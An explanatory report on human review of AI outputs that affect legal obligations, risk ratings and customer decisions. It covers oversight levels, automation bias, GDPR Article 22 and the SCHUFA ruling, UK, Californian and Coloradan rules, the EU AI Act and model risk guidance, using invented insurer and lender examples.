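# Human review of AI outputs that affect legal obligations, risk ratings and customers

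## What it means for a person to review an AI output

In a human review of an AI output, a person examines the output and can accept, change or reject it. The output may be a summary of a new regulation, a risk rating for a supplier, a paragraph in a board paper or a decision to refuse a loan. A review point is a step in a workflow where a person must examine the output before anyone uses or acts on it.

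Review is one part of human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises EU institutions' use of personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in 2025. The paper defines oversight as at least one person actively monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. Oversight can also take place before launch, when staff test the system, or long afterwards, in an audit.

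### One rating, from audit report to board paper

In an invented example, an insurer buys payroll services from an outside firm. Each year the firm sends the insurer an independent auditor's 90-page report on the firm's security. The insurer's staff give the report to a language model, which writes a half-page summary and proposes a risk rating of "low". The summary omits a finding on page 61 that 6 of 25 former employees in a sample could still log in to the payroll system a month after leaving. Under the insurer's rules, this finding should have made the rating "medium".

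At this point the mistake is fairly easy to find. An analyst who has the report open beside the summary and knows that leavers' access is a common weak spot might reach page 61 in twenty minutes.

A procurement manager then renews the contract for three years. The renewal form shows the price, the service record and a risk rating of "low". Because of that rating, the manager skips the security questionnaire that medium-risk suppliers must complete. The manager could still ask for the audit report, but nothing on the form gives a reason to.

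Next, a dashboard for the risk committee counts the ratings. It shows that 80% of the insurer's suppliers are rated "low" (192 of 240). If the payroll firm were moved to "medium", the count would fall to 191, or 79.6%, which the dashboard would still round to 80%.

Finally, somebody drafting the quarterly board paper summarizes the dashboard by writing that supplier risk is stable, with four in five suppliers at low risk. A director cannot find the error in that sentence, because it would read the same if the rating were correct. It would also read the same if the model had missed serious findings in 30 of the 192 reports, even though the true share of low-risk suppliers would then be 67.5%.

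### What an output can change

Some AI outputs change what an organisation believes it must do. Many firms keep an obligation register, a list of the legal duties that apply to them, with an owner and controls for each. If a model's output omits a reporting deadline set by a new rule, the register has no entry for it, no one owns the duty, and the firm may find out only after it has broken the rule.

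Other outputs change what the organisation believes about its risks. Examples are the supplier rating and a model's assessment of control effectiveness, meaning whether a safeguard, such as an approval or a reconciliation, is well designed and works in practice. An error in one of these outputs misdirects money and attention.

A third group of AI outputs changes what happens to a customer, such as whether a loan is approved or a claim is paid. Several laws single out significant decisions, which have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, but each law defines them differently.

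The difference matters for review because customers can object. Someone who loses a claim usually knows it and may complain, but nobody complains about a duty missing from a register, and a supplier has no reason to dispute a flattering rating. The organisation therefore has to look for its own mistakes about duties and risks. One output can also have more than one effect. If the payroll firm also held policyholders' bank details, the wrong rating could lead to a loss for customers who had never heard of the rating.

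### Degrees of human involvement

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, issued a toolkit for supervising AI on 25 May 2026. It is non-binding and covers AI ranging from older machine learning to agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). A bulletin on Mondaq sets out the toolkit's four-level scale of human involvement. The right-hand column below applies the four levels to the invented insurer.

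| Level | What the system can do | The supplier rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | It cannot act on its output. A person uses the output or ignores it. | The analyst writes the rating and may consult the model's proposal. |
| Human-in-the-loop | It acts only if a person approves. | "Low" enters the supplier file when the analyst approves it. |
| Human-on-the-loop | It acts unless a person disapproves. | "Low" enters the file after five days unless the analyst objects. |
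| Human-out-of-the-loop | It acts without human involvement. | "Low" enters the file at once. |

An in-the-loop rating takes effect only if the analyst approves it, while an on-the-loop rating takes effect unless the analyst stops it. If the analyst is on holiday, the in-the-loop rating is held and the on-the-loop rating goes through.

Human-in-control means that a person has the final word, but it doesn't specify how they use it, so this level may be less safe than it sounds. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. It attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer, or to miss what the machine missed, even when other evidence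 shows the machine is wrong. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. Data protection law has a related test, meaningful human involvement, which depends on whether a person took a real part in the decision or only passed on the machine's answer.

Organisations define the terms for human oversight differently. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, listed six common forms of oversight in the June 2026 consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Its definition of human-in-the-loop matches IOSCO's, in which a person approves every decision, as with a health insurance claim. IOSCO's human-on-the-loop allows a person to veto any output, but under the FSB's looser definition people intervene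 periodically or only where necessary, and may never see most outputs. The FSB's example is a chatbot that handles routine enquiries and alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated. The EU's Ethics Guidelines, as In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* summarises them, use human-in-the-loop more loosely still, for any active human involvement in the process. A policy that promises a "human in the loop" therefore means little unless it also states whether an output can take effect without approval.

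The other four forms on the FSB's list can sit alongside any of IOSCO's levels:

- Human-in-command is oversight from above. People decide how much autonomy the AI has, set its limits and manage its overall impact. The insurer's chief risk officer might let an agent rate suppliers with contracts under £50,000 and no others.
- AI-in-the-loop uses AI to help people with their monitoring. A second program could compare each summary with the audit report and alert an analyst when a finding is missing.
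- A kill switch lets a person halt or restrict the system, either all at once or by handing work back to staff in stages. The FSB gives the disabling of algorithmic trading as a use for complete shutdown.
- Contestability gives people a way to appeal against an output and obtain redress, for example when a customer suspects that bias lay behind a refused loan.

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026 and strengthened the parts on agents. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

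### Before effect, after effect and on appeal

Reviewing an AI output before it takes effect can prevent harm. The EDPS considers oversight of a running system potentially the most consequential kind because a person can still intervene in time. But review at this stage causes delay and takes a reviewer's time on every case.

Checking a sample of outputs after they take effect takes less work than reviewing each one beforehand. It is a reasonable way to discover that a model often skips auditors' findings, but a poor way to catch an error in a particular decision. The FSB draft suggests that people periodically spot-check the outputs of generative AI to confirm that they stay consistent over time. Suppose the insurer rechecks 12 of its 240 ratings each quarter, picked at random. The payroll firm has a 5% chance of being among them, so the sample will probably miss the mistake in its rating.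 If 30 ratings are wrong, however, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 81%.

Review on appeal, or human intervention, takes place after an automated decision, usually because the person affected asked for it. People can appeal only if they know that an automated system has made a decision about them, and the EDPS points out that they do not always know. Appeals also reveal only errors that went against the person affected. Applicants whom a lender wrongly refused may appeal, but those it wrongly accepted have good reason not to.

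### What the reviewer is checking for

A review can serve accuracy, legality, fairness or accountability, and the person who suits one of these purposes often cannot serve another.

An output is accurate if it agrees with its source and with the facts. To check this, a reviewer needs subject knowledge, access to the source and enough time to read it. In the example, that reviewer is the supplier analyst.

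To review an output for legality, the reviewer checks whether the law allows the organisation to do what the output proposes, and whether the organisation has followed the steps the law requires. A credit score can predict default very well and still rest on data that the lender had no right to use. A lawyer or compliance officer can spot that, but may not know whether six lingering log-ins out of 25 is a bad result.

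Fairness is hard to judge from a single file. A loan officer looking at one refusal cannot see that the model refuses applicants from one district twice as often as applicants elsewhere with the same income and debts. To find that pattern, a reviewer needs the results for all applicants and some statistical training.

Accountability requires a named person who answers for the decision and has the power to change it. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, human oversight of the algorithm was insufficient and lacked clear authority, because the external advisory group Ofqual had set up had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The FSB draft likewise says that overseers need sufficient ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

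Seniority matters too, because the analyst can answer for one rating but hardly for the insurer's choice to have a model rate its suppliers. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports a similar view of generative AI from executives at the Bank of England and IOSCO. They say that overseeing individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks, and that firms must assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process.

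### Measuring a reviewer's work

Three rates describe how a reviewer performs. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. The false correction rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The override rate is the share of all reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 ratings, 50 of them wrong. The reviewer changes 60, correcting 30 wrong ratings and making 30 right ones wrong. The number of wrong ratings is still 50 after the review, although the reviewer's rates may look respectable. The override rate is 6%, the catch rate is 60%, and the false correction rate is about 3% (30 of 950).

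An organisation can read the override rate from its logs. To calculate the other two measures, it has to know which outputs were wrong. One way to find out is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the reviewer's queue.

### How common review is

Most organisations that use AI report that people check its outputs. For *AI Adoption Research* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. Of the 16% that were using AI, 84% reported at least some human input or checking of AI outputs, 67% reported significant input or checking, and 2% reported none. The figures don't show how often checking caught errors. They also rely on one person's account, because the interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology in each business, and they miss any AI that staff used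 without telling that person.

Surveys in finance have mainly measured how much the AI decides. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports responses from 118 firms to a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. Some automated decision-making was involved in 55% of AI use cases. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions alone but was designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Decision-making was fully autonomous in 2% of all use cases.

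The same firms rated their use cases by materiality, which covers the size of the possible harm, the number of people affected and the importance of the function. The survey's definition focused mainly on the firm, with measures such as financial exposure, customer numbers and the effect on solvency. Firms rated 62% of use cases as low materiality and 16% as high.

The two regulators published a new survey on 26 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents had deployed agents, mostly to recommend actions that people then decided on and carried out. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. The detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial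 Services* (2026), and the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed since 2024. The 2% figure was a share of use cases in 2024 and of firms in 2026, so the match is not evidence that autonomy stayed the same.

Opinions among compliance staff vary more than these practices might suggest. *Human in the loop*, by Moody's, which sells risk and compliance software, reports that in a study of 600 risk and compliance professionals, 42% considered human oversight mandatory and about 5% were comfortable with fully autonomous systems.

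## Decisions about people for which the law requires human involvement or review

Most laws that require human review of AI outputs protect people affected by a decision, such as someone who is refused a loan or whose job application is rejected. These laws rarely cover a supplier's risk rating or a gap in an obligation register, for which firms rely mainly on guidance from supervisors.

A firm can put an employee at the end of an automated process without changing any results, so these laws need a way to distinguish real participation from a formality. In the EU, a significant decision made without real human participation is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK and California, such a decision is usually lawful, but the firm must give the affected person information and a way to challenge the decision or opt out.

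### The EU's restriction on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

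A firm may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

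The GDPR doesn't define human involvement. Under guidelines on automated decisions that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a machine's profiles to people, with no actual influence on the result, the decision still falls under Article 22.

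If nobody took a real part in the decision and no exception applies, the firm has broken the law even if the result was correct. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### When a score is itself the decision

Lenders often buy a credit score from one company and make the lending decision themselves. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on this arrangement in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21).

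SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency to explain the score and erase data that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The regional data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

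The Court held that Article 22 has three conditions, and found that a score like SCHUFA's can meet all of them:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly, to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person.
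3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, even though the lender sent the refusal.

The ruling applies where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. In that case, the credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates the score, and it must qualify for one of the three exceptions.

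The Court also relied on the law's purpose. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not apply to the agency. The applicant could not use the rules on automated decisions to get an explanation of the score from the agency, and the lender generally would not have one. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a firm can breach it even if the person never invokes the right.

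The judgment set no threshold for drawing strongly on a score. A lender that refuses 99% of applicants with low scores is close to the facts in SCHUFA. A lender that combines the score with income, existing debts and an interview, and often lends despite a low score, has a good argument that it falls outside the ruling. Many lenders are between these two cases.

### Whether Article 22 has changed

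The EU had not amended Article 22 of the GDPR as of December 2026, but the European Commission proposed a rewrite in November 2025 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposed text lists when a firm may take a fully automated decision, and provides that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would abandon the current structure, which prohibits these decisions with limited exceptions.

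The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, appears to have resisted the change. A compromise draft from early 2026 seemed to remove it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A law firm's summary of that position mentions no change to automated decisions (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026). Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, so the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling still apply.

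### Involvement before a decision in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describing the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

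Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO interprets those words in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the rules on automated decision-making (ADM) apply only if a system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement.

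A system that applies a rule someone has already set may not be making a decision. If a shop chooses which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the shop made the decision. A lettings platform does make a decision when it uses tenants' payment history and behaviour to judge who may rent a property, and that decision is significant because it affects access to housing. Freezing a bank account can also be significant, but recommending a film usually isn't. If a firm cannot reliably tell which people a decision seriously affects, the ICO expects it to protect everyone the decision applies to.

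For involvement to be meaningful, the ICO considers that the person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks; and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

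The person should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are therefore insufficient, because they leave decisions about some people unchecked. The person must also act before the firm applies the decision. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement. A human resources manager who looks at clocking-in data and then decides whether to warn an employee about lateness is meaningfully involved. Nobody is meaningfully involved if an algorithm sets a factory worker's pay for each shift and no one reviews the result.

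Profiling makes the test harder to pass because a reviewer may struggle to explain or challenge a score built from hundreds of details about someone's behaviour. The ICO therefore expects firms to consider how heavily a decision relies on such a score.

### Intervention after a decision in the UK

UK law usually allows a firm to make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement if it provides the four safeguards in Article 22C. The firm must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. It may not justify the decision by "recognised legitimate interest", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes, and stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data.

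Meaningful human involvement while a firm is making a decision takes that decision outside the rules on solely automated decisions, but offering human intervention afterwards does not. For example, a lender that promises to have an employee reconsider any automated refusal on request has provided a safeguard, but the original refusals still count as solely automated.

The standard for the reviewer is similar in both cases. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls for a suitably qualified reviewer with the power to change the decision and access to all the relevant data the system used. The reviewer must also consider any new evidence from the person. The firm has one month to act on a request, and up to two more months for complex or multiple requests.

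People need to understand a decision before they can challenge it, and a general privacy notice isn't enough. For a loan, the ICO suggests an applicant might need to know which data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The ICO also advises firms to monitor the results of human reviews, since frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system.

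Firms can therefore choose between involving a person in each decision and automating decisions with safeguards. An employee who clicks "approve" without considering the case provides neither meaningful involvement nor a safeguard. The firm may then wrongly conclude that the safeguards don't apply, and so never tell people they can ask for a review.

The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still presents the guidance as a draft, although the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). The ICO will withdraw its older guidance once the new version is complete. It must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, expected later in 2026 according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026). Articles 22A to 22D bind firms in the meantime, and ministers can make regulations specifying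 what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

### What the UK regulator found in recruitment

The ICO published a report on recruitment on the same day as its draft guidance. It had engaged with more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most of them believed that their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

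The tools typically scored each candidate's suitability. Employers told hiring managers to review the scores and select candidates by hand, and considered this meaningful involvement. But employers could not consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applicants. Managers looked closely at the candidates with high scores and were unlikely to review those with low ones.

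In one case study, a tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every score but concentrated on the greens, read some of the ambers and glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The green candidates in the same recruitment round did receive a human decision.

These findings come from the employers that the ICO engaged with, so they don't show how common the problem is across the economy. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and human resources professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. The case study is useful mainly because it shows that review is likely to fail for rejected applicants. Rejections created the legal risk, but managers spent their time on the people they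 might hire.

### California's three conditions

California's privacy agency has written its test of human involvement into binding regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For there to be human involvement, a person must:

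1. know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

All three conditions must hold. For example, a senior manager with full authority does not meet the second condition if they look only at the score, and a junior analyst who studies the whole file does not meet the third if they cannot change the result.

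The regulations apply to decisions that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. If no person meets the three conditions, the business must notify people before it uses the technology, explain its use on request and generally let them opt out. The business does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who understands the output, considers the relevant information and has authority to overturn the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for these decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

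The California and UK rules give firms a similar choice. However, a Californian may be able to refuse automation in advance, while the UK safeguards mostly take effect after the decision.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

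Colorado's law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. Baker Botts' *Colorado repeals and replaces AI Act* explains that the law's definition of the technology includes outputs that guide or assist a human decision as well as those that make one. A conscientious reviewer would take a decision outside the equivalent rules in the UK or California, but not necessarily in Colorado. If the reviewer gives real weight to the AI's score, the score may still have materially influenced the result.

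Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) lists the law's main duties as disclosure, an explanation after an adverse outcome, correction of data and meaningful human review. According to *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the right to review applies only in some cases, many industries likely to use the technology are exempt, and only the Attorney General can enforce the law. The Attorney General must make detailed rules before the law takes effect, and those rules could affect how much a reviewer has to do.

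### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems as well as individual decisions. For systems it classes as high-risk, it divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own credit model can be both.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and the assessment of people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a later assessment. Software that translates an applicant's documents or indexes a case file could qualify. Systems that profile people never qualify, which rules out most credit scoring systems.

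Adding a human approver doesn't necessarily make a system preparatory. The European Commission consulted on draft guidelines on this subject until 23 June 2026. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that under the draft a system remains high-risk if the person who receives its output cannot in fact overturn it.

For a high-risk system, the duties then follow in order:

1. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (Article 14). It builds oversight measures into the system where feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to put in place.
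2. The system must enable the overseers to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. What this involves depends on the circumstances.
3. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26).
4. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, report serious problems and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell people when it uses a listed system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

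Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, for which two people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. A deployer of a credit model might satisfy the Act with staff who watch the system and can step in. But the Act expressly leaves the GDPR unaffected, so Article 22 of the GDPR still applies if nobody takes a real part in the individual refusals.

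The high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation separate from the proposed GDPR changes, postponed them. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 6(3), 14 and 26. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text.

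Many older systems will stay outside the duties even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market or in use by then only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Until December 2027, the main provision on reviewers' skills is Article 4, which covers all AI systems. It requires firms to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but, since the amendment, explicitly doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level.

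### The tests compared

| Law | What triggers it | What the person must be able to do | If no person took a real part |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Consider all relevant data and change the decision | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same kind of decision, with no meaningful human involvement | Understand the system, consider the relevant data and alter the decision before it applies | The decision is usually lawful with four safeguards, including human intervention on request. |
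| California regulations, compliance by 1 January 2027 | A decision on lending, housing, education, work or healthcare without human involvement | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and change the decision | The business must give notice and offer an opt-out or, under the exception, a human appeal. |
| Colorado SB 26-189, due 1 January 2027 | Technology that materially influences a consequential decision | Review and reconsider an adverse decision, in some cases | The duties can apply whether or not a person took part. |
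| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, from 2 December 2027 | Use of a high-risk system | Understand, question, override and stop the system | The deployer may breach Article 26 if its overseers lack competence or authority. |

### A clerk who approves 200 refusals a day

In an invented case, a lender's model scores applications for personal loans and flags those below a threshold for refusal. A clerk reviews 200 of these proposed refusals a day, which allows 2 minutes and 15 seconds for each in a seven-and-a-half-hour day with no breaks or other tasks. The clerk's screen shows the score, three short reasons and an "approve" button. To disagree, the clerk must open the application in another program and write a justification. In a month of 21 working days, the clerk changes 4 of 4,200 proposed refusals.

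The low number of changes doesn't prove that the clerk is rubber-stamping, because even a careful reviewer would change little if the model were very accurate. But the clerk usually decides without opening the application, which is a serious weakness under every test that requires a reviewer to consider the relevant data.

Under the GDPR, an authority would probably treat the refusals as solely automated. The lender would have to show that automation was necessary for the loan contract, that the applicants had consented, or that a specific law allowed it. In the first two cases, the lender would also have to offer human intervention. If the score came from an outside agency, the SCHUFA ruling could make that agency responsible for an automated decision as well.

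In the UK, the clerk's approvals resemble the hiring manager's glance at the red candidates. The lender could make the clerk's involvement real by allowing ten minutes a file, but 200 files a day would then take more than 33 hours, enough work for five clerks. Alternatively, it could accept that the refusals are automated and provide the safeguards. If 5% of refused applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the lender would need five hours of staff time a day. This would take much less staff time, but nobody would ever look at the cases of the other 190 applicants.

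The lender could also combine human involvement with the safeguards. One clerk could spend ten minutes on each of the 40 applications nearest the threshold, which would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. Those 40 decisions could have meaningful human involvement, while the other 160 would need the safeguards. The lender would also need to consider any loans the model approved without human involvement, because granting credit can be a significant decision.

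California's test would produce a similar result, since the clerk doesn't analyse the other relevant information. But the test may not apply to this lender, because the state's privacy act exempts data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, which generally includes the data in a personal loan application. Separate laws on credit refusals may still require the lender to give reasons. Under Colorado law, the score very likely materially influences the refusals, and hiring five careful clerks might not change that. The lender would first need to check whether it is exempt.

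Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk under the AI Act. A lender that first put such a model into service in January 2028 would need to give the person overseeing it, such as a clerk, suitable training and real authority to override the scores. These duties would not apply if the model had been in use since 2026 without significant design changes.

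## What financial supervisors expect of human review

Data protection laws cover the clerk's loan refusals because each one affects an applicant. The payroll firm's "low" rating doesn't directly affect any individual, so none of those laws requires anyone to review it. Financial supervisors can still hold the insurer responsible for the rating. They don't need a rule about supplier ratings, because they already expect a regulated firm to manage its risks, keep control of the work it outsources and name the senior people responsible for each part of the business.

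### How general rules reach an internal rating

Suppose a former employee of the payroll firm uses one of the log-ins that were left active to steal policyholders' bank details. A supervisor would ask how the insurer chose the supplier, what it knew about the supplier's security and why the renewal form showed "low". It would learn that a model had omitted a finding and that an analyst had approved the summary. The insurer would still be responsible, because it chose to rely on the model.

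In the UK, the regulator can also investigate individual managers. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager of a bank, insurer or other regulated firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. For a chief risk officer who lets a model rate 240 suppliers, reasonable steps might include finding out how often the model omits findings, giving analysts time to open the audit reports, and acting when someone raises a problem. The officer would be unlikely to have to read all 240 reports.

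*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, found no firm arguing for a change to this accountability model. Many firms were still considering how to comply with it as they automated more of their work. Mills agrees that the regime still applies, but expects that firms and regulators will need to work out how it operates when systems act more autonomously.

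These general duties apply widely but give little detail. Under the UK's data protection rules, a reviewer must consider the relevant data and be able to change the decision. A duty to manage risk does not specify whether the analyst must read all 90 pages of an audit report or only the summary. Supervisors fill some of that gap with guidance, the longest-standing of which covers models.

### Model risk guidance

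Banks have used statistical models for decades to price loans and calculate capital. They can lose money if a model is wrong, or if staff use a sound model for the wrong purpose. In guidance on model risk, supervisors generally ask a bank to list its models, rank them by importance, monitor them in use and validate them, which means having people independent of the developers test them.

Validation can measure how often a model makes an error, which an analyst cannot learn from reviewing a single output. For example, the insurer's validators could give the summarising model 200 old audit reports in which experts had already marked 500 serious findings. If the model omitted 30 of those findings, its omission rate would be 6%. The validators still could not tell whether the next summary would omit a finding, so the insurer may still want the analyst to check it.

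In the UK, the main text is the Prudential Regulation Authority's Supervisory Statement 1/23 (SS1/23), which took effect in May 2024. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes SS1/23 as a live supervisory expectation "with enforcement bite". SS1/23 applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital, so the invented insurer could borrow from it but would not have to follow it.

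Firms seem to like SS1/23 but doubt that their usual validation methods will work for newer kinds of AI. The Bank of England (2026) summarised three roundtables it held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants called the statement pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Several also considered traditional validation unsustainable as generative AI and agents spread, because it depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. They wanted risk managers to focus more on testing and monitoring whole systems and on limiting the results those systems can produce. These were the firms' views, not the Bank's, and firms have an interest in validation that takes less time.

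The best-known US guidance is SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get changes made. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, which are similar to the conditions the FSB set out for human oversight 15 years later. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables still cited SR 11-7 as the US approach in late 2025. Its status may have changed by December 2026, so a bank that relies on it should check whether the US agencies have revised or replaced it.

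Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has a guideline called E-23 that takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions must assess the risk of each model and apply more scrutiny to the riskier ones.

In its AI risk management guidelines, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) urges firms to apply controls in proportion to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use, according to The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. MAS also has a framework for AI agents that gives more detailed guidance on how firms can authorise and record an agent's actions and escalate them to a person.

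A firm first has to decide whether the tool counts as a model. A credit-scoring tool plainly does, but the answer is less clear for a language model that summarises audit reports, particularly if staff use it through a general office assistant that isn't listed in the model inventory. If the firm classifies it as ordinary software, validators may never test it, leaving the analyst as the only check on its output.

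### The FSB's conditions for meaningful oversight

The FSB's work covers AI of any kind, so the classification matters less. The tenth of its 12 sound practices is about human oversight. In the June 2026 draft, the FSB distinguishes meaningful from nominal oversight by whether the people overseeing the AI have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

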